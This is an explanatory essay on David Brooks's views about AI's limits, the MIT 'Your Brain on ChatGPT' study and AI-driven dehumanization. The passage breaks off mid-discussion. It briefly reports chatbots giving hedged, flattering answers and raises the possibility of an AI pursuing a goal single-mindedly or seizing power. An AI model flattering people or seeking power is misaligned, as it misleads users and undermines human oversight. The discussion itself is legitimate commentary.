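# David Brooks on the limits of AI and what remains distinctively human

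## Who is David Brooks, and what did he first say AI lacks?

David Brooks is an American journalist and author who wrote an opinion column for The New York Times from 2003 until January 2026. He describes himself as a conservative, and for much of that time readers knew him mainly as a political commentator. Since early 2023 he has also written about artificial intelligence, arguing that it lacks much of what makes up a human mind and that people should cultivate those qualities.

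Brooks wrote about 2,000 New York Times columns over 22 years, according to Washingtonian's *Why David Brooks Is (Mostly) Done With Politics*. In February 2026 he became a staff writer at The Atlantic and began a five-year fellowship at Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs. He took the Yale post to host lectures and make a weekly podcast on the questions of "the humanist tradition", according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A pundit's next act*.

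His subjects had drifted away from politics long before that. The Road to Character (2015) and The Second Mountain (2019) are about how to build a good and meaningful life, and How to Know a Person (2023) is about seeing other people accurately and making them feel seen. When he left the Times, his editor Kathleen Kingsbury wrote that his commentary had been "as much about sociology and moral philosophy as it was about politics" (quoted in TheWrap, *David Brooks Joins The Atlantic After 22 Years*). He told AARP that society is "over-politicized and under-moralized" (*Columnist David Brooks Wants to Heal America's Divisions*). Some of his many critics accuse him of picking facts to fit his worldview.

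In his column *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't*, Brooks (2024) calls himself "a humanistic and liberal arts type". He tends to judge AI by asking how an activity shapes the people who do it and whether anyone stands behind the words on the page, whereas an engineer might start with what a system can do and how fast it is improving. In a 2025 passage that the blogger ayjay (2025) reposted, Brooks listed "runaway technology" among the forces of dehumanization (seeing or treating people as less than fully human).

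Brooks was already writing about what machines can't do in February 2014, when he predicted in *What the computers cannot do* (2014) that a great memory and any mental work that follows rules would lose value, while enthusiasm, long-range strategy and a grasp of the essence of things would become more valuable. Later that year, in *Our machine masters* (2014), he argued that people define themselves by what machines and other animals cannot do, so as machines take over reasoning, people will come to see social skills, emotions and moral intuitions as the human part. In a 2015 column carried by the Press Herald, he passed on the author Geoff Colvin's advice that people should ask which activities they will insist on having other people perform, and not even ask which jobs computers can't do, because computers were getting good at so many things. In 2023 Brooks returned to the question of what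 computers can't do.

### Language models in early 2023

A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a late-2022 Association for Psychological Science column, the psychologist Alison Gopnik explained that developers train the model by giving it a few words and having it predict the next few, over billions of cases. Each time, they adjust it to make the right continuation more likely. A chatbot uses the same kind of prediction to answer a question, adding one likely piece of text after another until the reply is complete.

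OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this technology to the general public, in November 2022. The University of Virginia's business school, UVA Darden, described it as one customization of the model GPT-3.5. It wrote fluently on almost any subject. Full Stack Economics noted in *I can't stop thinking about the implications of ChatGPT* that programmers were already using a related OpenAI model to help them write code. In *Who gains and loses from the new AI?*, published on the blog Marginal Revolution in December 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen likened the new systems to individual tutors and thought that ChatGPT excelled at "ordinary, bureaucratic prose". But ChatGPT was also unreliable. Gordon and Murray (2023) called its output "informed BS" in *Why ChatGPT may be the most human form of A.I. yet*, published in Fortune's newsletter for executives.

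### The February 2023 column

Brooks opens his February 2023 Times column, *In an age of AI, major in being human*, by describing a picture that won a first prize at the Colorado State Fair in the summer of 2022. Jason Allen made it with the image generator Midjourney, as InsideHook reported. It shows three singers from behind, as if from the back of an opera stage, with a fantasy palace all around and vague squiggles beyond them that may or may not be an audience. Brooks thinks it looks cool at first glance and then, after a second, "kind of lifeless".

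Brooks borrows his account of what goes wrong from L.M. Sacasas, who writes The Convivial Society, a newsletter on technology and culture. Sacasas had tried to look at the picture closely and found that "my experience of the image began to devolve rather than deepen". His essay, *Lonely Surfaces*, also gives a reason that Brooks does not quote. In the passages that NAB Amplify reproduces, Sacasas says he finds "another mind" when he looks at a Bruegel or a Rembrandt. He can ask what the painting means because someone who shared a world with him composed it. An AI image may startle him, but he has nobody to ask what it means. More skillful image-making would not obviously fix that, since Sacasas objects to the absence of a person as well as to sloppy squiggles.

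Brooks generalizes from the picture to AI art and prose in general. He writes that it is often "bland and vague" and that it lacks a "humanistic core", by which he means an individual's passion, pain and longings, and a life of felt experience.

Brooks's central inference is that AI will probably take over a lot of today's mental work, and that this will force people to "double down" on the talents that only they have. He suggests that AI may matter most for its failures, because by falling short it "reveals who we are". This reasoning identifies what is distinctively human by subtracting what machines do well from everything a mind does. Brooks hedges the diagnosis with "probably" and "may be", but he hedges less when he tells college students to look for skills "that machines will not replicate" and to avoid classes that teach an impersonal, linear, generalized way of thinking, because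 AI will beat them at it. His advice leaves room for both the sciences and the humanities, since a coding class can serve as well as a painting class if it exercises the right abilities, and he names six.

Brooks lists a distinct personal voice first, because AI often produces the impersonal prose of corporate communications and academic journals. He wants students to read flamboyant stylists (George Orwell, Joan Didion, Tom Wolfe, James Baldwin) and develop their own voice.

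Brooks next lists presentation skills, by which he means giving a good speech, connecting with an audience and organizing fun and productive gatherings. He takes the reason from Cowen, who wrote that earlier information technology favored introverts and that the new bots would favor extroverts, since people would have to keep showing that they are more than "one of them". Cowen's argument holds whether or not AI is any good at speeches, because if bots can produce acceptable prose, writers have to show that they are something else. Brooks adds the claim that AI will not replicate these skills.

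Brooks also leaves out the gloomier half of Cowen's post. Cowen thought that bots might soon copy the best-known writers effectively, and that the rewards for outdoing the bots would go to a shrinking share of people. He answered the complaint that bots lack originality by asking how many humans have it. A month later, in *AI is improving faster than most humans realize* (2023), Cowen warned that many people were "in for a shock".

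For the third skill, "a childlike talent for creativity", Brooks cites Gopnik, who observed that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, "tends to veer from the banal to the completely nonsensical". Children somehow come up with ideas between the obvious and the crazy. In her column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gopnik describes a four-year-old on the Berkeley campus who noticed a clock high on the bell tower and, after some minutes' thought, explained that people must have put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. When asked why the clock was there, GPT-3 replied that it was to tell time.

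Gopnik credits children with two abilities that the models lacked. They build theories of how the world works, which let them go beyond what they have already seen, and they explore by acting on the world to learn more about it. Brooks repeats both points and advises students to take classes that exercise the imagination. But Gopnik was writing about "current AI systems". She described researchers trying to build curious, exploring machines and left open whether they would succeed. Brooks makes a much stronger claim when he lists creativity among the talents "that only humans possess".

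Brooks argues that because AI is good at predicting the next word, people should get good at being unpredictable. He recommends developing an unusual worldview by learning ideas from distant times and places, such as Epicureanism, Stoicism, Thomism and Taoism. He expects contrarians to be valuable in an age when conventional thinking is "turbo-powered".

Empathy is the skill closest to his own books. He writes that machine thinking is great for finding patterns of behavior across populations but poor at understanding "the unique individual right in front of you". A model takes in masses of data "about no one in particular". Literature, drama, biography and history train students to understand individuals by showing them what goes on in other people's minds.

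The last skill is situational awareness, by which Brooks means a person's practical feel for the situation she is in: when to follow the rules and when to break them, how fast to move, and which decisions will avoid disaster. (AI researchers use the phrase differently, for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.) This feel comes from experience, historical knowledge, humility in the face of uncertainty and a reflective life, and a person holds it "in the body as well as the brain". This is the only skill on his list for which he says nothing about AI, so the reader has to infer that a system with no body and no past could not have such knowledge.

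Brooks ends with his best teachers. He mostly can't recall what was on their curriculum, but he remembers who they were. They were passionate about knowledge and showed students how to be rigorous with evidence and admit error, and he wanted to be like them. He says nobody will ever get that kind of knowledge from a bot. He hopes AI will force people to distinguish "useful information" from humanistic knowledge, which leaves a person "wiser and transformed".

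Brooks drew this contrast long before ChatGPT. In an earlier column, *The Humanist Vocation* (copy at West Chester University), he quotes a teacher of Western civilization named Weintraub, who despaired of students whose answers sounded like "mere words, mere verbal formulations", without the pain or joy the subject should have stirred in them. Brooks would later make nearly the same complaint about AI prose. *Something Big Is Happening on Campus* (Brooks, 2026) opens with a more hopeful example, Roosevelt Montás, a teenage immigrant in New York who rescued a volume of Socratic dialogues from his neighbors' discarded books and found that Socrates changed his life.

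### Three kinds of claim

In the column, Brooks moves quickly between claims about what AI produces, claims about what AI has inside it, and advice. These need different evidence, so it helps to consider them separately.

Brooks's claims about AI's output are that its prose is bland and bureaucratic, that the prize-winning picture seems lifeless on a second look, and that GPT-3 swings between the banal and the nonsensical. Anyone can check these claims by reading the text and looking at the picture. They describe the systems of 2022 and early 2023, and a better model could make them out of date without affecting his other claims. Brooks later expressed doubts about where AI's limits lie.

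When Brooks writes that AI work lacks passion and pain, or that it does not spring from a person's imagination, he is describing where the work comes from, which readers can't tell from the text alone. He thinks the prose is flat because no one with a life wrote it. But Weintraub's students had inner lives and still produced mere words, and a system with no inner life might conceivably produce something vivid. So Brooks could be right about where AI prose comes from even if that prose becomes livelier.

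Brooks's advice to students depends partly on a forecast about which abilities machines will fail to copy, and partly on a view of what education is for. The advice to learn presentation skills, at least as Brooks gives it, depends heavily on the forecast, and so does the hope that contrarians will be in demand. On his view, reading Baldwin or learning to understand another person's point of view would be worth a student's time even if AI could do both. In the 2015 Press Herald column, he was already recommending literature to widen one's repertoire of emotions.

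## How did his view of AI's limits change between 2023 and 2025?

In a July 2023 Times column, Brooks called himself a limitationist, meaning someone who thinks AI is a great tool but will never replace a human mind. The column was about Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whom Brooks had taken for a fellow limitationist. Hofstadter had recently told an interviewer that "human beings are soon going to be eclipsed", and Brooks used the remark as his title, according to *The AI Revolution*, a commentary on an education blog.

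### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a mind could arise from mechanical parts. In January 2018 he published an essay in The Atlantic comparing Google Translate's translations from French, German and Chinese with his own. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) reproduces the essay's subtitle, which describes the program as "a long way from real understanding". Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* quotes his description of how he translates. He reads the text and lets its ideas set off related ideas until he has "a rich halo of related scenarios" in mind, most of it unconscious, and only then looks for words in the other language. He thought Google Translate was shallow roughly because it turns words into words without any such halo.

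Brooks was happy to read this. Then an AI newsletter reported that Hofstadter had changed his mind and linked to a podcast. Brooks listened to it and phoned Hofstadter, who told him that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me".

To Hofstadter, intelligence is the ability to pick out the "essence" of a complicated situation, or what matters most in it, and people do this mostly by analogy. For example, someone might notice that a quarrel over a parking space has the same structure as a border dispute. Hofstadter told Brooks that AI could not think this way two years earlier but now did so all the time. As *The AI Revolution* summarizes the column, he concluded that AI was developing consciousness and added that it was improving at an astonishing rate while human brains were not.

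The LessWrong forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes much of the podcast interview, in which Hofstadter explains how his view changed. When he took up AI around 1960, a single typing error could ruin a program. He saw AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid, and he expected that to take hundreds of years. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, and went on to translate between languages, answer difficult questions and write poetry. Computers' ability to translate, which he had belittled in 2018, had helped change his mind by 2023.

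The design of the models also surprised Hofstadter. A language model passes signals through its network in only one direction to choose each piece of text. Hofstadter, who had called his book about the self *I Am a Strange Loop*, would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. Commenters under the transcript pointed out that a chatbot does loop in one respect, because each new piece of text becomes input for the next. Hofstadter suspected that the human mind was less mysterious than he had imagined. He said this made him feel "diminished", and that he thought about AI every day and hated it. On timing, part of him said five years, part of him said twenty, and part of him had no idea. He also granted that the systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people.

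In 2014 Brooks had named grasping the essence of things as one of the abilities that computers would make more valuable. Now someone who had spent a career on the question was telling him that computers could do it. The call shook him, according to *The AI Revolution*, but he continued to see AI as an inanimate tool.

There is a case for remaining a limitationist. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Chess turned out to need less of a mind than Hofstadter had supposed, and the same might be true of analogy. But each time a limitationist makes this argument, one more ability stops counting as a sign of a mind, and eventually the claim that "it's only a tool" no longer helps anyone predict what AI will fail to do.

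Brooks also seems to have misjudged his ally. Hofstadter says in the interview that he never saw a reason in principle why computers couldn't rival human intelligence, but had thought it was very far off. The *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* post traces his private worries back to at least 2014, four years before the Atlantic essay. Hofstadter changed his mind about how soon AI could rival us, whereas Brooks was making a claim about what AI can ever be. That change doesn't refute Brooks, but he lost a supporter, though one who had never quite shared his reasons.

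### OpenAI and catastrophic risk

In November 2023 OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within days. Brooks wrote a column about this, which ran outside the Times in the Oman Observer as *The fight for the soul of AI* (2023). He admits in it that he has found AI "incredibly hard to write about" because nobody can know whether it is leading to heaven or hell, and that his attitude "shifts with my mood". He is equally persuaded by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who predicts a vastly better world, and by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who describes how it could all go wrong.

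This is an odd thing for a limitationist to write. Although a tool that is no match for the human mind could still do terrible damage, someone confident about AI's limits would normally have some grounds for doubting the most extreme forecasts, and Brooks doesn't offer any.

He had visited OpenAI's headquarters that May and liked the people. Many had joined when it was an obscure nonprofit lab, and they struck him as earnest researchers who were not mainly in it for the money. But he remembers thinking, "This isn't going to last." He believed there was too much money around and that the staff, whether or not they knew it, were in a race to put out products. He also found them torn over safety. Mark Chen, a researcher, recalled being apprehensive the day OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 and wondering whether they had got the safety right. Yet everyone Brooks spoke to was devoted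 to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks.

Brooks calls the company a "fruitful contradiction". A nonprofit board oversaw a for-profit business, and the staff tried to combine a scientist's curiosity with a capitalist's drive and a regulator's caution. He ends by saying that "the literal safety of the world" depends on whether Altman will preserve that mixture or give in to commercial pressure.

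Brooks treats the danger as a matter of character and workplace culture, which is consistent with his book The Road to Character. In the column, he proposes no law, outside inspector or limit on what companies may build. This is a gap in his argument. If the world's safety depends on one company's culture, and he expected the money to destroy that culture, he needed to say who should step in when it fails.

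Brooks has kept commenting on the politics of AI, and in August 2026 he discussed the public backlash to AI and data centers in PBS News Hour's *Brooks and Capehart on Trump's 'forever trade war'*. But he takes no position on regulation in either the OpenAI column or his long 2025 conversation with Cowen.

### The case against fear

In July 2024, eight months after the OpenAI column, Brooks told Times readers not to be afraid of AI. The optimism of *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't* is unusual because it rests on AI being weaker than its promoters say. Brooks writes that AI can impersonate human thought because it can combine ideas people have already produced into words and images that make sense to us. But he denies that the AI "mind" (his quotation marks) is like a human one. He says it lacks consciousness, understanding, biology, self-awareness, emotions, moral sentiments and agency.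 He adds that it has no worldview of its own, built from a lifetime of experiences that will never occur again.

In February 2023 Brooks had listed skills, such as giving a good speech, that anyone could test by comparing a student's work with a chatbot's. The 2024 list is mostly about inner qualities, such as feelings. This makes his position much harder to disprove, because a new model might write a moving eulogy and still feel nothing. It also makes his position less useful for deciding whether to fear AI, since a system with no feelings could still help a criminal break into a bank.

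Brooks concedes that "bad people will use A.I. to do harm", but answers that most people are "pretty decent" and will use it to learn more, innovate faster and produce things like medical breakthroughs. *Critique of 'Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't' by David Brooks*, another LessWrong post, says misuse is the only harm he names and faults him for passing over the risk that AI could threaten humanity's existence. His answer on misuse is also weak, because a decent majority is little reassurance if a few others can do enormous damage. He would need to address how much harm one person with AI can cause and how well everyone else can defend against it.

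A system could do great harm by single-mindedly pursuing a goal somebody gave it, whether or not it wants anything in Brooks's sense. Perhaps he thinks AI's lack of agency answers the remaining concerns, since a machine that wants nothing will not want to seize power, but that argument requires a definition of "agency."

His conclusion is almost the one he reached in February 2023, that AI's failures will remind people what makes them human. But his examples are now taking care of each other, reading deeply, growing spiritually, finding kindred spirits and having a good time. People mostly do these things for their own sake, so unlike a speaking skill that a student learns to stay employable, they would remain worth doing even if a machine could do them.

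### The conversation with Tyler Cowen

Tyler Cowen interviewed Brooks at 92NY, a New York cultural center, on July 22, 2025. In the transcript, *David Brooks on Audacity, AI, and the American Psyche* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Brooks calls AI a great tool and says he is "unthreatened by it". He doesn't think it has understanding, judgment, emotion, motivation or "most of the stuff that the human mind has".

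In support, Brooks recalls being told on a visit to OpenAI several months earlier that the company was going to create a machine that could think like a human brain. His neuroscientist friends replied that this would be a neat trick, since they don't know how human brains think. But their reply assumes that engineers have to understand a thing before they can build it. Hofstadter was frightened because language models did things he couldn't reconcile with their design. And in the OpenAI column, according to the copy in the Oman Observer, Brooks himself had quoted Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford doctoral student, on how AI researchers are "constantly being surprised" by their own field.

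A better reason for his confidence comes up when Cowen asks how he differs from the economist Milton Friedman, one of his mentors. Brooks sides with the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason ought to follow the passions. Brooks thinks that perception is 90 percent of thinking, and that people's quick aesthetic judgments about what is in front of them determine the reasoning that follows. He doesn't explicitly apply this to AI, but if he is right about people, a system without emotions lacks most of what human thinking consists of.

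Two stories Brooks tells in the same conversation complicate this view. An astrophysicist he knows had worked on a problem with eight senior colleagues for months. They put it to AI, which solved it in a couple of hours "with a little extra prompting". Economist friends told him that AI can solve problems that only a few elite economists can solve. Brooks gives no names or details, so nobody can check these stories, but he evidently believes them. A problem that occupies nine astrophysicists for months is unlikely to be pure calculation. Solving it presumably requires deciding which approaches to pursue, which most people would call judgment. Brooks could reply that he means another sort of judgment, about people and how they live.

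Brooks, who tries AI every day, finds it "pathetic" on culture, psychology, sociology and politics. He says it is great as a travel agent but "basically useless for my own research", because it collects whatever random websites have about love. To get around this, he asks it to take on particular voices. For instance, he asks what the psychologist Jean Piaget would say and whether Piaget would disagree with Erik Erikson.

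This is the experience of one person, though he uses AI daily, and his explanation of it doesn't fit well with his larger claim. Better sources would fix the problem if bad websites are the cause, but not if AI can't understand love. The Piaget trick helps at least somewhat, which suggests that the model already contains some of the better material but doesn't use it in its default answer.

Cowen then asked how good a 900-word column in Brooks's manner would be if OpenAI's model o3 wrote it and Anthropic's Claude improved the style. Brooks knew that Cowen had tried this and liked the result. He said he had not tried it himself, partly because he was afraid that "I might be impressed" and partly because AI can't possibly predict an idea he hasn't thought of yet. He hoped AI would be behind him, "but I'm not going to try".

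He was performing for a friendly audience, and it would be unfair to make too much of the word "afraid". But his other reason is weak, because Cowen was offering him an easy way to find out whether decades of writing columns had made his ideas unpredictable. In 2023 he had told students to become unpredictable so that machines couldn't copy them.

Brooks was warmer about AI when he took audience questions. Asked whether human intellect had peaked, he agreed with Cowen that AI is "a new form of intelligence in the world" and expected it to make people smarter. When Cowen suggested that AI would also make people more objective, Brooks replied that he finds the models blander. He said their answers are hedged and written to please, and that Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek had been too nice to him. He also said AI companies had "stolen" much of their data from the Times, then softened the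 word to "taken". When another questioner asked how AI might realign the political parties, he doubted that technology matters as much as people's direct experience. Catastrophic risk did not come up, and the only AI danger he called truly serious was that students would let it do their work.

### A wobble and a return

Hofstadter's alarm about AI shook Brooks in July 2023, and he was openly torn that November, but he never fully changed his mind. By the summer of 2024 he had returned to his original conclusion, though it is less clear why. He doesn't mention Hofstadter to Cowen or explain why a system that can find the essence of a situation should still count as having no understanding. Given his remark about his moods, he may have stopped worrying without resolving the concern.

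He did not return to quite the same position, though. He told Cowen that people "vastly overvalue the power of intelligence" and that what a person desires is the most important thing about them, and his next book was to be about motivation. Someone who believes this can call AI a new form of intelligence and accept that it outdoes a team of astrophysicists without feeling threatened, because he no longer relies on intelligence to set humans apart. Brooks did not have this answer ready in 2023, when Hofstadter told him that machines had begun to think.

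## What does he say AI does to the people who use it?

The same month he spoke with Cowen, Brooks wrote a column about the one AI danger he had called truly serious, that students will let AI do their work. Most of his earlier writing on AI was about what the machines lack, but since the summer of 2025 he has written more about what happens to the people who use them. This part of his case doesn't depend on AI being weak. The worry grows as the models improve, because a student is more likely to keep using a chatbot that does her homework well.

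### Excellence without effort

In the column, which ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Junk food for the mind* (2025), Brooks says he is generally optimistic about AI in scientific research, medical diagnosis and tutoring. But he thinks AI also offers "excellence without effort", the illusion that people can think well without working hard at it. His main evidence is an experiment at the MIT Media Lab.

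Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, divided 54 people into three groups and had them write essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. Most were students at five Boston-area universities, according to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, and they had 20 minutes to answer a real prompt from the SAT, the American college admission test. Each person did this three times, in the same group each time, while the researchers recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers then estimated connectivity, which is how strongly activity in one part of the brain was linked to activity in others.

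The people who wrote without tools had the strongest and most widespread brain connectivity, and the ChatGPT users had the weakest. Brooks reports that total connectivity was 34 to 48 percent lower in the search engine group than in the unaided group, and up to 55 percent lower in the ChatGPT group. About 83 percent of the ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from their own essays, and as a group they were the least likely to feel that the essays were theirs.

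Brooks says that the sample is "really small", that the paper has not been peer reviewed, and that its authors have been careful not to overhype it. But he goes further than they do. He cites the saying that neurons that fire together wire together, calls this the key implication, and concludes that people who let a bot think for them are diminishing their intellectual potential. The main results, however, describe brains during the writing. Someone who takes a taxi uses her legs less during the ride, but whether they get weaker depends on how often she takes taxis and how much she walks otherwise.

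The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a fourth session, in which 18 of the participants switched conditions. People who went from using ChatGPT to writing unaided still showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, while those who switched the other way remembered more and showed wider brain activity. If these findings held up, they would suggest that students should learn to write first and bring in AI later, but they rest on fewer people than any of the study's other results.

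Nataliya Kosmyna, the lead author, told Scientific American for its article *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that the study cannot show whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term. The researchers add on the project's website, also titled *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that they tested one AI product on one kind of task and that the findings may not generalize.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticize the study more sharply in their commentary, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They also point out that Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses on pairs of electrodes, enough that some will come out positive by chance, without making clear how they corrected for this. A "significant connection" in the study is one that is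 stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Kosmyna's paper also reports one of the fourth session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places.

Brooks sums up the study as "more effort, more reward", with the search engine users in the middle. But Stanković and colleagues note in their commentary that the search engine users did not differ detectably from the people with no tools in quoting their essays. The search engine users had outside help too, but they still had to write their own sentences. People unsurprisingly struggle to quote sentences a machine wrote for them, and those who say such an essay isn't fully theirs may be right.

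So the MIT study is weak support for Brooks's claim about lasting harm, though the claim may well be true. Schoolwork might provide better evidence. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool to help people reflect on their AI use, summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI can do for them, and they did persistently worse on later supervised tests of what they had retained. Other things in students' lives also changed over those years, but this research measures learning directly, whereas Brooks has to infer it from brain signals.

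Brooks is persuasive on how students gradually come to depend on AI. He retells the story of Alex, a student whom Hua Hsu interviewed for The New Yorker. Alex first said he used AI only to organize his notes, but admitted in person that he used it for any type of writing. Brooks doesn't think such students are lazy. Most of those he meets are frantically busy, often with activities outside class, and they naturally save time on whatever seems trivial. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' AI habits, found that responsible use did not automatically come with seniority or experience, which gives some reason to doubt that students will grow out of this dependence. The study also suggests that students who delegate their thinking may get worse at it and so need to delegate more.

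Brooks thinks this makes motivation the crucial question. He asks whether students want to clear their schedules or become educated, and he wishes people were more ashamed of using AI to think less.

### Who thrives and who doesn't

Brooks took up motivation at length in *The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age*, an Atlantic essay of June 2026. He starts with offices, where AI has so far made people busier. The workplace analytics company ActivTrak studied the digital activity of more than 10,000 workers. When people adopted AI, the time they spent on email, messaging and chat apps more than doubled, and their use of business software rose by 94 percent. In a paragraph that Substrate's *Need for cognition* quotes, Brooks adds that their focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9 percent. These figures don't show whether the extra activity accomplished anything, but they fit his view that AI can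 fill a person's day without making her think any harder.

He then states what he calls a guiding principle of the AI age, in a passage that Political Wire (2026) excerpted: "When intelligence is plentiful, volition is valuable." By volition he means the will to take on hard things and keep at them. The reasoning resembles ordinary economics, in that a competent analysis no longer sets a person apart if anyone can get one for a few cents. More then depends on who bothers to ask a good question, check the answer and keep going. The argument holds only as long as AI does not supply the persistence too.

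To predict who will have this drive, Brooks uses a trait that psychologists call need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking. People high in it like difficult games and dense books, while people low in it avoid mental effort when they can. The trait correlates with intelligence, but some brilliant people dislike work. Brooks sorts AI users into three types by their need for cognition.

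People with a low need for cognition become Productive Passengers. They rely on AI and get more done because it makes the work so easy, but Brooks expects their abilities to decline for the same reason. He cites Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, who found that people who solved problems with AI for about ten minutes and then lost access to it did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. In another study he cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22.4 percent when they had to work without it after getting used to it.

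Reluctant Optimizers have a medium need for cognition. They know AI could hollow them out and resolve not to let it, but they are busy and their resolve fails. They produce more, but much of it is mediocre. In a survey for the software firm GoTo, 43 percent of workers admitted to submitting AI-generated material they suspected was poor or contained errors. Brooks thinks they lose both interest in their work and the ability to argue with a machine. In one experiment he cites, people who had used AI on one task and then did another without it reported 11 percent less intrinsic motivation and 20 percent more boredom. In another, researchers at the Wharton School programmed an AI to give some wrong answers, and people accepted them 80 percent of the time.

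He traces the Optimizers' trouble to a clash between two attitudes to work. Traditional schools assume students become better thinkers by struggling with hard tasks, while technology companies try to remove every difficulty between a person and a result. A headmaster, Chris Sibben, showed his students a film that more than 200 artists had spent over five years making. The students were baffled, and one said AI could have done it in five minutes. The remark alarms Sibben and Brooks because the student thinks only the finished film matters, and not how making it changed the artists.

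The Mental Marathoners have a high need for cognition. Some people train for years to run 26.2 miles, even though a car can cover the distance, because they want to be able to run it. Brooks expects Marathoners to treat thinking the same way and to use AI to take on harder things. They might write out their own analysis before opening a chatbot, ask it for hints instead of answers, or do one task without AI after each task they do with it. He mentions hardly any losses for them, but he does say that such people can be very hard to persuade once they have reached a conclusion, even as the evidence against it builds up. That seems a serious weakness in people who are supposed to be using AI to challenge their own thinking.

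The research doesn't establish these types, though they are easy to recognize. As Brooks describes them, none of the studies sorted participants by need for cognition and showed that the low scorers declined while the high scorers improved. The colonoscopy study even suggests otherwise. The specialists' unaided detection rate fell, and it would be odd if most people who got through years of difficult training disliked mental effort. Perhaps what people lose depends less on their personality than on which part of the job they hand over and how often they still practice it.

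Brooks also uses the MIT study again, less carefully than before. He writes that people's brain connectivity falls by as much as 55 percent when they use ChatGPT, compared with when they don't. But the 55 percent came from comparing separate groups of people. This time he also leaves out the warnings he gave in 2025 about the small sample and the lack of peer review.

Brooks uses these types to forecast what he calls cognitive polarization, in which some people use AI to think more and others, "maybe most people", use it to think less. He fears that society will divide into something like two species, with the Marathoners ever happier and more productive and the rest in "a kind of mental underclass". Doug Belshaw, who writes the blog Substrate, thinks Brooks has a point about need for cognition but calls the worry about an underclass overblown and the typology "a little twee". Brooks doesn't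 give enough support for his forecast. Even if AI weakened some people's skills and strengthened others', the gap would have to keep growing and carry over from one part of life to the rest. But someone may let AI write all her reports at work and still spend the evening on a chess problem.

### Can people learn to want to think?

Brooks's remedy is to reorganize schools around volition. He thinks they load children with content and then pick out the clever ones, and that boredom, grades and grade inflation crush the desire for mental effort. People can't simply decide to be more curious, he says, but they can put themselves in situations that arouse curiosity. He draws on the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, whose self-determination theory is that people feel motivated when they control their choices, are getting better at something, and are among people who care about them. He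 would also give students great people and works to admire, and apprenticeships with mentors who love what they do.

Much of this was good advice before ChatGPT, and Brooks was already recommending some of it. AI makes it more urgent, because a bored student who once had to do at least some of the work to pass can now skip nearly all of it.

The essay drew several friendly replies. In The Common Reader's *Will Imagination be the Key to Thriving in the Age of AI?*, Henry Oliver agrees with Brooks about schools and apprenticeships but thinks he leaves out imagination. "Motivation relies on imagination," Oliver writes. He argues that to set out on a difficult quest, people have to imagine that they might complete it, and that novels give them models of how a life can go. He therefore recommends reading the great writers of quests, from Dante to Dickens and Tolstoy.

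This fills a gap, because Brooks wants schools to help students discover what is worth wanting, and it is hard to want a kind of life one has never imagined. But Oliver's evidence is thin. He points out that Dickens influenced the economist William Stanley Jevons and that Milton influenced Darwin, but Jevons and Darwin were exceptional readers. Their examples don't show that assigning Dickens to a reluctant teenager would make her more ambitious, and some students would have an AI summarize the book.

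Luca Rossi, who writes the newsletter Refactoring, loved the essay but objects in *Mental marathoners* (2026) that Brooks frames the need for cognition, or hunger to think, as something people are born with or without. Rossi would rather ask how people can increase it. He gives the encouraging example of chess and Go, where machines surpassed people long ago and human players have since become much better by watching them.

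Brooks does not treat the trait as fixed. Late in the essay, he says he has so far been writing as if it were "some sort of ingrained trait", and then corrects this. He says willpower has some hereditary basis but is also "extremely sensitive to context", and that the polarized future "is not inevitable". He then asks almost exactly what Rossi wants him to ask. Rossi's impression is still understandable, because Brooks spends most of the essay predicting people's futures from how much they like to think, and corrects himself only after dividing them into two species. If context matters as much as he says, the three types describe how people behave under particular teachers, bosses and deadlines, and tell us less about who will thrive.

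### Thinking more of bots and less of people

By September 2026, Brooks had shifted his focus from how people think to how they regard each other. In another Atlantic essay, *AI Is Already Making Us Less Human*, he argues that thinking more highly of bots makes us think less of people. He cites experiments from Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024).

When people judge a whole category, an example they have just thought about can pull their judgment toward that example. For instance, people who have just thought about a politician in a scandal trust politicians in general less. To explain these experiments, Kim and McGill propose that when an AI seems to have feelings, people start to treat it as relevant to their idea of a human being. They still credit it with much less of a mind than a person has, so it lowers their view of humans in general.

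In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of a humanoid robot. Half saw it dancing, which makes it seem more emotional, and half saw it doing parkour. They then rated proposals such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing workers in tiny capsule rooms. On a seven-point scale, average support was 3.04 among those who had watched the dancing and 2.64 among those who had watched the parkour. The gap was 0.38 times the typical spread of the answers (d = 0.38), which by convention is between a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

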